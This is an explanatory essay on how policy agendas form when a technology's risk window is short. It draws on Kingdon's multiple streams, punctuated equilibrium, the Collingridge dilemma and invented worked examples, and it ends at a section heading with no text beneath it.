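# How policy agendas form when a technology's risk window is years rather than decades

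## What is a policy agenda, and when is a risk window short?

A policy agenda is the list of problems that officials, and people close to them, are paying serious attention to at a given time. The list is short because a legislature sits for a limited number of days and a minister can read only so many briefs. Most conditions that someone regards as a problem get no official attention in a given year. Political scientists who study agenda-setting ask how a problem gets onto the list, why it drops off, and when attention leads to a rule.

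Most theories of how policy agendas form are based on problems that unfold over decades, but some technologies seem to leave less time. A product can go from the laboratory to hundreds of millions of users within a few years. If it then proves dangerous, it may already be too late for a government to change its course easily. The harm from a slow-onset risk, such as climate change, builds up over decades. Whether governments handle the two kinds of risk differently depends partly on how agendas form and partly on how much time they have to act.

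### Three agendas

In ordinary speech, "the agenda" covers several lists. The public agenda is the issues that people argue about and think government should deal with. The government agenda is the issues that officials are working on. The decision agenda, a term from the political scientist John Kingdon, includes only issues up for an actual decision, such as a bill due for a vote.

Cobb and Elder (1971), in *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, distinguished the public's agenda, which they called systemic, from the government's, which they called institutional. Their examples of the institutional agenda, legislative calendars and court dockets, include what Kingdon later separated out as the decision agenda. They argued that the institutional agenda always lags behind the systemic one because institutions have inertia, and that the lag grows in times of depression, war and technological change.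 If they were right, government will be especially slow to take up issues raised by a fast-moving technology. But they reached their conclusion about the lag by reasoning and did not measure it.

They explain more concretely why items get stuck. Officials give priority to old business. Medical care kept coming back to the US Congress through the 1950s and early 1960s until a law passed, and Social Security returns from time to time because Congress keeps adjusting it. Both take up time that a new problem would need. A new item also needs at least a few powerful sponsors inside the institution who can trade support with the sponsors of other items. And people have to accept that the matter is the government's business. For decades many Americans thought federal aid to education was not, so Congress never seriously weighed its merits. Much also depends on which institution a group approaches.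 The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People got nowhere when it first pressed its demands on Congress and the presidency, but did much better in the courts.

Public concern can also influence officials on some aspects of an issue but not others. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of this literature, describes a 2024 study by Schiff of social media discussion of AI and the agenda of the US Congress. Public attention preceded policymakers' attention only when people were discussing the economics of AI. Discussion of AI ethics had no such influence, even though policymakers were becoming more interested in ethics.

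Putting an issue on the government agenda and reaching a decision on it are separate steps. Signé reports that in 2015 Herweg and colleagues divided the process into two stages. In the first, advocates attach a proposal to a problem, and in the second, they assemble the votes and get past anyone with a veto. Øvald, in 2024, thought this still overstated what the first stage produces, and in her revision it yields a commitment to act rather than a finished proposal. A minister who promises to "do something" about a chemical has put it on the government agenda, but she can leave office without anyone having drafted a bill.

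### The risk window and the policy window

A risk window is the time between the first credible warning about a technology and the point when its main harm has happened or it is too entrenched to control easily. A technology is entrenched when users, investment and habits make it hard to change. A policy window is a limited period in which a proposal has a real chance of adoption. Signé describes policy windows as brief and says that a crisis, an accident or the work of committed advocates may open one.

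The risk window depends on how fast a technology spreads, how soon it does damage and how hard it is to replace, while the policy window depends on politics. An election can open or close a policy window even if the technology stays the same. A thirty-year risk window may contain several policy windows, so a government that misses one can wait for the next. A five-year risk window may contain only one, or none. A policy window can also open after the risk window has closed, typically because the harm has become visible, and the government then legislates about a technology it can no longer easily change.

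### Five dates

Five dates let us compare one technology with another. The right-hand column shows them for a hypothetical product, a cheap, heat-reflecting roof coating that turns out to release a toxic compound when it rains.

| Date | What has happened by then | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | Someone with evidence has described the danger in public | 2001: a chemist publishes measurements of the runoff |
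| Entry on the government agenda | Officials are seriously working on it | 2004: a parliamentary committee opens an inquiry |
| First binding rule | A body with authority has adopted a rule that people must obey | 2007: parliament bans new sales |
| Rule in force | The rule applies to actual conduct | 2009: the ban takes effect |
| Entrenchment | Changing the technology has become costly | 2008: a third of homes have the coating, and builders leave out air conditioning because of it |

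The risk window lasted seven years, from 2001 to 2008. The warning took three years to reach officials, and they took three more to produce a ban. The ban took another two years to apply, which brought the total to eight. Parliament passed the ban within the risk window, but it took effect a year after the window closed.

Now suppose that the coating had sold slowly and become entrenched only in 2031. The same parliament, at the same pace, would have had 22 years to spare. A risk window is therefore short in relation to something, namely the time that institutions take to get from a warning to a rule in force. "Years rather than decades" is a rough way of putting this, and it works because institutions often need many years. The arithmetic has one more consequence. Write *W* for the year of the warning, *F* for the year in which the rule takes force and *E* for the year of entrenchment. The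 time to spare is

(*E* − *W*) − (*F* − *W*) = *E* − *F*,

and *W* drops out. An earlier warning makes the risk window longer on paper, but it helps only if it brings the rule forward or slows the spread of the product.

Real cases are messier. The main harm may come before entrenchment, in which case the year of that harm replaces *E*. A technology may be in use everywhere before anyone warns about it, so the last date comes first and only future harm can still be prevented. Some technologies never get a binding rule because governments and professions rely on soft law, meaning guidelines, standards and commitments that shape conduct without being legally binding on everyone. Historians can also reasonably disagree about which warning was the first credible one.

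### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard explanation for why it is hard to act at the first date, when everything is still easy to change. He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him as saying that early in a technology's life "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and that once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

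*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's own example, the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Those effects are now well known, but the car is very hard to change. Collingridge's explanation was interdependence, meaning that other technologies grow up around the first, so changing one means changing many. The environmental-law scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), also stresses that by the time the harm is clear, firms and users have an interest in carrying on.

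Parson points out that the dilemma has exceptions, because people do sometimes control a technology in time. His best argument is that a new technology need not bring a new kind of danger. A new type of engine still burns fuel and gives off exhaust, and chemists can work out what the exhaust will do before the engine goes on sale. Regulators have handled risks of this sort well, but have done worse where the mechanism of harm was new, even if the product was familiar. Parson also disputes the example that Collingridge thought strongest, nuclear power. Three Mile Island and Fukushima exposed the public to so little radiation that projected deaths from it are about zero. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, with about 4,000 later cancer deaths projected. This harm is far smaller than the cataclysm that people feared in the 1970s. Parson credits redundant layers of safety equipment,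 a small number of plants run by technically competent organisations, and almost no opposition to strict control. An entrenched technology can therefore sometimes be controlled, at least where its owners want it controlled too.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless but control was still possible. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find and fix quickly and cheaply, a property he called corrigibility. Of the five dates, this advice aims to delay entrenchment rather than bring the warning forward. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers quote the dilemma but neglect much of what he proposed to do about it, such as keeping several technical options open or preferring many small units to a few huge ones.

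Croy objects that Collingridge's remedy, corrigibility, needs some of the foresight that Collingridge said was unavailable. Corrigibility costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have said what monitoring it would cost or whether the expense was worthwhile. Croy replies that ignorance comes in degrees, since people could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of the first cars. This seems right, and it matters for short risk windows because it means the useful question about an early warning is how much people knew at the time.

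### The pacing problem

Lawyers have a related worry about speed. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the pacing problem as one "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". "The Pacing Problem" was already the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book he edited with Allenby and Herkert in 2011. Marchant argues that the gap is widening because innovation is speeding up while legislatures deadlock and agencies and courts get slower. Some technologies then fall under outdated rules and others under none. The writer Larry Downes made much the same observation in 2009, that technology changes exponentially and legal systems change incrementally, but he was mostly optimistic about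 it.

The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma have different remedies, though people often treat them as one idea. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still would not have known what to write in a law about cars. Marchant partly concedes this. He does not want statutes meant to last twenty years for a technology that nobody yet understands, because "they'll be obsolete in six months", and he asks for rules that are easier to revise.

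Parson's history suggests that law normally lags behind technology and that the lag is often survivable. Millions of dirty cars went on the road before governments began to clean them up. Those who want controls tend to lose at first and win later, as the harm grows more obvious and engineers show that a fix is affordable. Catching up can take decades, as it did with leaded petrol and asbestos, and Parson's condition is that nothing collapses or becomes irreversible in the meantime. That condition is the first to fail when the risk window is short.

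### Why nobody knows the length in advance

A risk window ends when either the main harm or entrenchment occurs, and until then its end date is a forecast. People can therefore dispute the claim that "we have only a few years", and for AI it is among the main points at issue. The evidence is usually thin, and the people arguing over it have something at stake. Parson cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is safe and political pressure pushes the estimate upward. The same pressure probably favours long estimates of a risk window whenever a profitable industry would bear the cost of acting early. Campaigners have the opposite incentive, because urgency helps a new item get ahead of older ones on the agenda.

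Even hindsight may not show whether a warning was right, because if a government acts on it and the harm never comes, the action may have worked or the warning may have been wrong. Parson describes this problem with experiments that some scientists feared could end in catastrophe, including early work on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) and collisions in particle accelerators. Experts assessed the risks, the research went ahead, and nothing terrible followed. He allows that this may have been good management, but also that humanity may have taken a dangerous step and been lucky.

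### Why these cases

Five technologies are worth comparing because they differ in what people knew and in who could have acted. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, were already widely used and thought harmless when chemists in the 1970s found a way they could destroy the ozone layer. With recombinant DNA, the feared danger lay in the research itself. That made it hard to assess but comparatively easy to control, because public agencies funded much of the work and the researchers formed a small community. Debate about gene drives, which are genetic constructs that spread through a wild population by passing to nearly all offspring instead of about half, began before anyone had used them outdoors. The effects of social media depend heavily on how people behave once they have it, which is the situation Collingridge had in mind. Parson noted a further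 difficulty with AI, which is that the term covers a great many techniques and uses, so a rule written for "AI" may cover too much or too little. Leaded petrol, asbestos and climate change are included as slower cases for comparison.

Five cases cannot prove a general law. These five are not a random sample, and they are famous partly because of how they turned out. They also differ in many ways, so if CFCs got binding rules faster than social media did, the cause might be the length of the risk window, but it might equally be the decade, the number of manufacturers, the availability of substitutes or the fact that ozone is easier to measure than teenagers' mental health. For AI, the later dates are still partly guesses. A few cases can still refute claims that something always or never happens. A single technology with a short risk window and a binding rule in force before the window closed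 would show that governments are not always too slow.

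## Why does political attention come in bursts?

Governments leave most of their policies nearly unchanged for years and then change a few of them a great deal. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They took the term from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had used it for species that barely change for long periods and then evolve quickly. In politics, a punctuation is a large, sudden change in attention or policy after a long period of small changes. If the theory is right, most of the time between a warning and a rule is spent waiting, and an institution's average speed is a poor guide to how quickly it will act in any particular case.

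### How a policy monopoly forms and breaks

The theory begins with scarce attention. Officials seldom lack information. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) describes how agencies, firms, scientists and campaigners bombard policymakers with material of very mixed quality. A government copes by dividing up the work. Small groups of specialists each look after one field, so many fields can be covered at the same time, but a president or cabinet can take up only a few problems at once and leaves the rest to the specialists.

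*Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic, 2018) says that a group has a policy monopoly when it controls what gets proposed in its field. The group usually consists of elected politicians, civil servants and interest groups, who also share a policy image, or picture of what the issue is about. For example, Jones and Baumgartner write that specialists once saw pesticides as a way to grow more food and civilian nuclear power as scientific progress. Someone who thinks of pesticides as a farming matter can sincerely dismiss a report about dead fish as irrelevant.

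A monopoly produces negative feedback: the system counteracts disturbances, roughly as a thermostat does. When outsiders complain, the specialists make a small adjustment and the policy continues. Beyer and colleagues use German citizenship law to show how long this can last. A 1913 law based on an ethnic idea of the nation lasted nearly 87 years, through the Weimar Republic, the Nazi dictatorship and the Bonn Republic. Lawmakers made only slight amendments to the rules in 1977 and 1990.

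Such a period can end when the policy image changes. German press coverage long treated the "guest workers" who came after the war as people whose place in society was uncertain, but it moved towards the idea that everyone born in Germany shared a civic identity under the constitution. A disaster or a statistic that keeps getting worse can change an image quickly. The issue may also move to a new venue, meaning another body with authority to decide on it. Political scientists call it venue shopping when advocates deliberately look for such a body, as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People did when it turned from Congress to the courts. According to Baumgartner, most of the action on tobacco in the United States came from new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted.

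Positive feedback then begins, with each change making the next more likely. New participants take the issue to another venue, its proceedings attract coverage, and the coverage attracts more participants, until the groups that held the policy monopoly can no longer keep them out. In 1999 the Bundestag let children born and raised in Germany become citizens regardless of their parents' descent, and cut the residence requirement for naturalisation to eight years.

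This account fits an established industry better than a new one. When a technology has just appeared, there may be no policy monopoly to break, and perhaps no agency that considers the matter its job. But a proposal about the technology still has to get through the same committees and votes, and Jones and Baumgartner's later work focuses on that obstacle.

### Friction

Friction is the costs and procedures that keep an institution from responding until pressure has built up. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) illustrates it with Social Security, the American public pension. After Congress amended the programme in 1939, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman asked for an expansion, advisory commissions favoured reform and committees held hearings. Members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would even have raised federal revenue at first,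 because new contributors would pay in long before they drew a pension. Yet Congress passed only two very minor adjustments in eleven years. Then, in August 1950, it raised benefits by 77 per cent and greatly widened coverage.

Jones and colleagues write the idea as a small equation. Let *S* be the strength of the signal from the outside world and *β* the benefit of responding to each unit of it. An institution with no costs would respond in proportion, so its response would be *R* = *βS*. With a cost *C*, the response becomes

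*R* = *βS* − *C*,

and nothing happens until *βS* exceeds *C*.

The equation leaves out the pressure that builds up before a burst. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares government to an earthquake zone. Friction locks two tectonic plates together while the pressure on them grows, and when they slip, they release what has accumulated. The slip is violent because the plates were stuck for so long, and it needs no sudden extra push. Similarly, a burst of legislation does not necessarily mean that the problem has just become worse.

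### What the budgets show

If governments adjusted smoothly to many unrelated problems, the yearly changes in what they do should follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Punctuated equilibrium theory instead predicts a sharp peak of cases where almost nothing changes, fewer moderate changes, and fat tails of very large ones.

Kurtosis reflects this shape in a single number. The calculation raises each change's distance from the average to the fourth power, averages the results, and divides by the square of the variance. Because of the fourth power, a change ten times as far from the average counts ten thousand times as much. If 98 lines of a 100-line budget stay the same, one grows by half and one shrinks by half, the kurtosis is 50. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its spread.

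Jones and colleagues calculated it for American data, mostly from after the Second World War, although the election and stock-market series go back much further. They sorted the results by how much agreement a change requires.

| What changes | Average kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 3 |
| Inputs: news coverage, elections, share prices | 6.4 |
| Policy process: hearings, statutes, executive orders, specialist coverage of Congress | 22.8 |
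| Budgets | 72.4 |

The three groups rank in the order the theory predicts, but the results within each group fit it less well. Passing a law takes more agreement than holding a hearing, so the theory predicts a higher score for statutes, but they scored 23.8 and House hearings 29.3. Executive orders scored only 9.8. A few extreme values can also dominate the calculation, so Jones and colleagues dropped every change above 1,000 per cent. When they instead fitted curves to the whole distributions, statutes came out more punctuated than hearings.

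Baumgartner and colleagues extended the test to 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium and found no normal distributions. Budgets were the most punctuated series in all three countries. They also used L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that is less sensitive to outliers, on which a normal distribution scores about 0.123. By this measure, the evidence for friction is strong at the last step, budgets, and weak before it. The two American budget series average 0.51, but the American inputs and policy-process series each average about 0.26, so moving from news and elections to hearings and laws seems to add no punctuation. In Belgium the averages rise at each step, from 0.24 to 0.30 to 0.64, though the Belgian data contain only ten yearly changes. The claim that punctuation grows with friction therefore depends heavily on budgets, and Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing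 debate about how best to measure punctuation even in budgets.

The budget pattern is hard to doubt. *A general empirical law of public budgets* (2009) documents it in many Western democracies, parliamentary and presidential, and at different levels of government, and Mallinson replicated it in Pennsylvania. Several of these researchers had also concluded that the large changes follow a power law, an exact mathematical relation between the size of a change and its frequency. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) urge caution about that conclusion in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, because the usual graphical test can mislead. Whether or not the changes follow a power law, very large ones are more common than a normal distribution would predict.

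The cause of the fat tails is harder to establish. People copy each other, and a bandwagon can produce a burst even in an institution with little friction. Jones and colleagues admit that they cannot separate imitation from friction, and Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, found that each contributed independently in Belgium. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, found that kurtosis fell modestly after the transition to democracy. A theory based on friction alone would predict the opposite, because a dictatorship has fewer people who can block a decision. They think a democracy processes information better, which would let it notice problems before they become emergencies.

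Urgency may also override friction. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) reports a study by Shafi and Mallinson of how 80 countries responded to COVID-19. Policy was about equally punctuated everywhere, even in federal and multi-party systems, where the need for more people to agree should have made it more erratic. Death rates were significantly higher in federal systems, which suggests that their trouble lay in carrying decisions out. This is only partly encouraging for short risk windows, because COVID-19 was already killing people when governments acted, and a technology that might do serious harm in five years does not put the same kind of pressure on a cabinet.

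### Bursts in public opinion

Yildirim (2022), in *Stability and change in the public's policy agenda*, studied nearly a million answers that Americans gave between 1939 and 2015 when pollsters asked them to name the country's most important problem. Abrupt shifts were more severe and more frequent in the public's priorities than in institutional agendas. Since people answering a poll aren't slowed by legislative procedure, limits on human attention must account for much of the pattern by themselves. The question probably exaggerates the shifts, because Gallup asks for a single problem, and someone who switches from crime to inflation is no longer counted as worried about crime even if she still is.

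This result is hard to reconcile with the table above, in which the inputs to government appear to change more steadily than its decisions. News and elections may be poor measures of what people worry about. The stage of policymaking also matters. Baumgartner and colleagues cite work by Jones, Larsen-Price and Wilkerson showing that American government reflects the public's priorities better in the early stages than in the later ones. Public alarm about a new technology could therefore lead quickly to hearings but subside before a bill is ready for a vote.

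### A threshold and a delay

An invented example shows why the speed of a risk matters to an institution with friction. Suppose the institution checks the pressure once a year, starts making a rule when the pressure reaches 10, and takes three years to finish. It sizes the rule to the pressure at the start of those three years. Pressure from a slow risk begins at 0 and grows by 1 a year, while pressure from a fast risk begins at 1 and doubles every year.

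| | Slow risk | Fast risk |
|---|---|---|
| Action starts | Year 10, at 10 | Year 4, at 16 |
| Rule arrives | Year 13, at 13 | Year 7, at 128 |
| What the rule covers | 10 of 13 units (77%) | 16 of 128 units (12.5%) |

The fast risk reaches the agenda six years sooner, but its rule fits much worse and it is much harder to catch up with. After the first rule, the slow risk has 3 uncovered units, which take another seven years to grow to 10. The fast risk already has 112 uncovered units when its rule arrives. If the institution starts again immediately, it will finish a rule for 128 units in year 10, when the pressure is 1,024.

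More generally, if pressure multiplies by *g* each year and rule-making takes *d* years, the finished rule covers a share of 1/*g*<sup>*d*</sup>, whatever the threshold for acting. An institution with a lower threshold of 4 units would start in year 2 and finish in year 5, with a rule for 4 units out of 32. This would leave 28 units uncovered instead of 112, but the share covered would still be one eighth. Cutting the rule-making from three years to one would raise the share to a half. The institution could also size its rule to a forecast, provided that enough people believed the forecast.

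Baumgartner and colleagues point out that real thresholds shift with circumstances. An issue gets attention more easily when officials are already working on a related one, and less easily during a war or an economic crisis. Officials may not measure a risk until it has become alarming. The example also treats pressure and danger as the same thing, but pressure depends on who has noticed the danger and whether they have organised.

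Some of the omissions make the fast risk look worse than it may be. No product can double its sales forever, and a late rule can catch up once growth slows. Many rules also apply however many units there are. An emission standard for cars covers the millionth car as well as the first, so lawmakers do not have to guess how many there will be. A poor fit is most plausible when the technology changes in kind while lawmakers are drafting the rule, or when the rule depends on a fixed number of inspectors.

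### Does attention fade afterwards?

The example assumes that pressure never falls. In a 1972 article, "Up and Down with Ecology", the American economist Anthony Downs proposed that public attention to domestic problems usually does fall, in a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, the problem attracts little public interest. People then discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it. Once they realise how much money and sacrifice significant progress would require, their interest gradually declines, and the problem enters a "post-problem" stage in which other concerns have replaced it.

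Downs based the cycle on his own impressions, so Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in data. They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In defence, 61 per cent of the changes came in the 1940s, and in environmental policy, 67 per cent came between 1970 and 1982. But in the areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after a peak, it averaged 66 per cent higher afterwards. Downs had allowed for this, writing that problems which have been through the cycle "almost always receive a higher average level of attention".

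The likely reason is that a burst of attention leaves behind new agencies. Each has staff, a budget and people who depend on it, and later governments tend to rebuild it instead of starting afresh. Replacements made up 38 per cent of the organisational changes in commerce in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Jones and colleagues found a matching asymmetry in their American data, where governments expanded into new fields in larger jumps than they withdrew from old ones. If the public discovers the costs of a policy before the law passes, there may therefore be no agency to keep the issue alive. Peters and Hogwood say Downs left unclear whether this discovery comes before or after the law passes.

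Polls on the environment, Downs's own example, show a similar mixture. According to *Environment an enduring concern*, from the magazine Resources, pollution and ecology fell sharply after 1970 in Harris polls that asked Americans to name the two or three biggest problems. But polls that asked about the environment directly found that it had become a lasting concern, like education and health. Gun control may have left the cycle more recently. *Why do issues whose time has come stick around* (2023) credits sustained activism by supporters of regulation with helping to pass the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act in 2022, the first major gun legislation Congress had adopted in almost three decades.

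Later data support the claim that attention peaks, but not the claim that it then falls back to its starting level. They are less helpful about how long a peak lasts. Peters and Hogwood counted by decade, so their figures cannot distinguish two years of interest from nine. With a five-year risk window, that difference could decide whether a bill passes in time. Signé cites research suggesting that social media speeds up attention cycles and shortens attention spans, which would leave lawmakers even less time.

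### Can the theory say when?

The main objection to punctuated equilibrium is that it describes the pattern of change without predicting its timing. Jones and colleagues respond by returning to the comparison with earthquakes. Nobody can predict a particular earthquake, but the number of earthquakes of each size follows a regular law, and seismology is still a science. The theory also makes predictions that could turn out false, such as that budgets will be more punctuated than news coverage in every country.

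Neither changes of government nor major crises are much help in predicting when political attention will shift. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a British study by John and Jennings in which only six of the 27 largest shifts in the Queen's Speech, where the government announces its plans, came in a new government's first year. Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, divide US federal spending from 1791 to 2010 into steady periods separated by breaks, which they associate with wars and economic collapse. This helps in understanding past changes, but wars and depressions are hardly easier to forecast than legislation.

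The earthquake reply is a fair defence of the theory, but it offers little help to someone with a deadline. Jones and colleagues pooled changes across whole fields of policy over about half a century. They found that large changes happen more often than a bell curve would allow, but they don't estimate the odds that a particular issue will see one in the next five years. Those odds depend partly on what else is competing for attention, and Fernández-i-Marín (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, objects that researchers usually study each policy field in isolation. Beyer and colleagues concede that the literature is still rather vague about what shifts attention, and say that researchers mostly borrow John Kingdon's idea of the policy window to explain it.

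## When does a policy window open, and what gets through it?

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) introduced the idea of the policy window. The book draws on documents and 240 interviews to study how ideas about health and transport reached the US federal government's agenda. Kingdon argued that a serious problem rarely produces a new policy unless someone also has a workable proposal ready and the people in power are willing to adopt it. A policy window is the brief period when all three conditions hold. Political scientists now call this account the multiple streams framework. It matters for short risk windows because preparing a proposal usually takes much longer than a policy window stays open.

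### Solutions in search of problems

Kingdon thought that policy solutions often come first, before officials have noticed a problem and compared ways of dealing with it. He adapted the "garbage can model", a 1972 theory by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen of how organisations such as universities make decisions. In an extract in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, he quotes their remark that organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be the answer". People back a solution because it would protect their jobs or enlarge their department, then wait for a problem it might plausibly solve.

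Officials are open to such offers because they are short of time and often don't know which policy they prefer. *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) also distinguishes uncertainty, which more information can reduce, from ambiguity, which it cannot. An issue is ambiguous when people can look at the same facts in several ways. COVID-19, for example, was an issue of public health, but also of civil rights, economic policy and globalisation. Research on a new technology may likewise leave officials unsure what kind of problem they have, and someone promoting a proposal can influence how they see it.

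### The three streams

Kingdon pictured problems, policies and politics as three streams that flow through government separately, each at its own pace.

The problem stream contains conditions that someone wants government to treat as problems. Officials learn about them from indicators such as the crime rate, from complaints about existing programmes, and from focusing events such as a severe accident. But someone has to interpret the indicators. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård uses the term "problem broker" for a person who presents a condition as a public problem and works to get policymakers to accept that view.

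In the policy stream, specialists such as academics, civil servants, legislative staff and interest-group analysts circulate proposals. Kingdon compared this to the primeval soup in which molecules collided before life began. Most ideas disappear, and new ones are more often combinations of old elements than real inventions. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and looks able to win a majority.

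The politics stream includes who governs, how the parties and interest groups line up, and the "national mood", which is what politicians believe the public thinks. Signé notes that even a newly appointed judge can change this stream. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, argue that in parliamentary systems the parties matter more than the mood or the interest groups, and that party experts also help develop proposals.

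Policy entrepreneurs join the streams, a step called coupling. They are people or groups that invest time, money or reputation in getting a particular proposal adopted. Kingdon likened them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Herweg and colleagues expect entrepreneurs to succeed more often if they are persistent, negotiate well and have access to decision-makers. They also need a minister or another elected leader to take up the idea and assemble the votes, often through concessions and package deals. The policy that passes may therefore differ a good deal from the original proposal.

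In the invented roof-coating case, suppose a group of engineers had wanted to license roofers since the 1990s, mainly to stop shoddy work. When parliament opened its inquiry into toxic runoff in 2004, they could have argued that licensed roofers would apply the coating more safely. A minister who needed something to announce might well have agreed. The country would then have licensed its roofers without stopping the compound from washing off the roofs.

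### How windows open and close

A policy window can open in the problem stream or the politics stream. A problem window opens when an indicator worsens sharply or a crisis draws attention, especially if the government starts to fear for its re-election. The entrepreneur then has to show that a favoured proposal fits the problem. A political window opens when a new government takes office or the national mood shifts. Politicians are then already receptive, and the entrepreneur has to find a problem that the proposal could solve. Herweg and colleagues cite the rise of Deng Xiaoping in China and Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union as changes of leader that led to remarkable changes of policy.

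Some windows open on a known date, such as an election or a budget renewal, while others open without notice. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) reports that Michael Howlett tested their frequency on Canadian data in 1998 and found routine windows far more common than random ones. This helps advocates who can plan ahead.

Windows also close easily. The Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* lists several reasons, drawn from a summary of Kingdon: the problem seems to have been fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) think most windows close before anyone has a chance to use them. If so, the obstacle is more often a lack of proposals that are ready when a window opens than a lack of windows.

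Researchers have not settled whether one specific measure or a whole programme of reform can get through a window at once. Several studies that Cairney and Jones reviewed suggest that governments sometimes adopt a vague solution, so someone has to repeat the coupling later, perhaps at another level of government, to settle the details. Such a law would count as a first binding rule among the five dates, even though it might change very little until the details were settled.

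### Softening up

Kingdon used the phrase "softening up" for the long period in which a proposal becomes familiar to the people who must accept it. Its supporters circulate papers, give speeches and introduce bills that have little chance of passing. They amend the proposal in response to objections and present it again. Kingdon wrote that this process "often does take years". Cairney and Zahariadis stress that attention can move to a new problem quickly, while solutions develop slowly. Policy entrepreneurs therefore work on solutions before the relevant problem arrives.

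Governments sometimes act well before a harm is expected. Fehsenfeld (2021) cites work by Jacobs on ten pension reform decisions in four countries. In many of them, governments imposed near-term costs on voters to keep pensions stable in the long term. But pensions are a favourable case, because officials can estimate decades ahead how many people will retire, and specialists have plenty of time to argue over the remedies.

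Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose work on punctuated equilibrium partly grew out of Kingdon's, doubt that softening up is always necessary. They argue that a venue with little commitment to existing policy may accept a radical proposal that an established committee would resist for years. Borrowing may also shorten the time an idea takes to gain acceptance, since a legislature that copies a working law from a neighbour has some evidence that it is feasible. Cairney and Jones point to six studies, of the European Union, its member states and US states, in which many solutions came from outside the political system that adopted them.

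### What this predicts for a short risk window

Several predictions about short risk windows follow from Kingdon's account, and the case histories can test them.

If softening up takes longer than the risk window lasts, it must begin before anyone warns about the technology for a proposal to get through in time. Early rules for a fast-moving technology should therefore resemble schemes already drafted for other purposes. A historian can check this by comparing the first binding rule with earlier bills and reports. A rule that specialists designed from scratch and an established legislature adopted within a few years of the warning would count against the prediction. An old proposal may still be a good one, because a new technology may cause a familiar kind of harm, as Edward Parson argued about engines and exhaust. The danger is that policymakers will adopt a proposal because it is ready,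 without checking that it suits the new technology.

A window that depends on the electoral calendar may also open too late. Let *L* be the length of the risk window in years, *s* the time that softening up takes, *d* the time from the election to a rule in force, and *T* the interval between elections. A useful election has to come after the proposal is ready but early enough for the rule to take force before the risk window closes. That leaves a stretch of *L* − *s* − *d* years. If the warning comes at a random point in the electoral cycle, the chance that an election falls within this stretch is

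(*L* − *s* − *d*) / *T*,

up to a maximum of 1, and it is zero if *s* and *d* together use up the whole risk window. Take four-year terms, three years of softening up and one year to bring the rule into force. With a five-year risk window, the chance is one in four. A thirty-year risk window would contain six or seven suitable elections. If the proposal had been ready on the day of the warning, even the five-year risk window would be certain to include one.

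The formula counts every election as an opportunity, although many change nothing. It also leaves out problem windows, which can open at any time. The prediction therefore applies only to rules that had to wait for a change of government. For fast technologies, these rules should tend to arrive after entrenchment.

Who is in office should also matter more when the risk window is short. Herweg and colleagues observe that specialists in a democracy may keep working on a proposal that the current government dislikes, because it might have a better chance after the next election. If the risk window closes before then, one unsympathetic government could decide the outcome.

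If Baumgartner and Jones are right about venues, the earliest binding rules should come from bodies with little existing policy to defend. Those bodies might be local, since three of the studies Cairney and Jones reviewed suggest that a policy entrepreneur can be more effective at a smaller scale of government. A case in which the first binding rules came from a long-established national committee would count against this prediction.

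### How well does the framework stand up?

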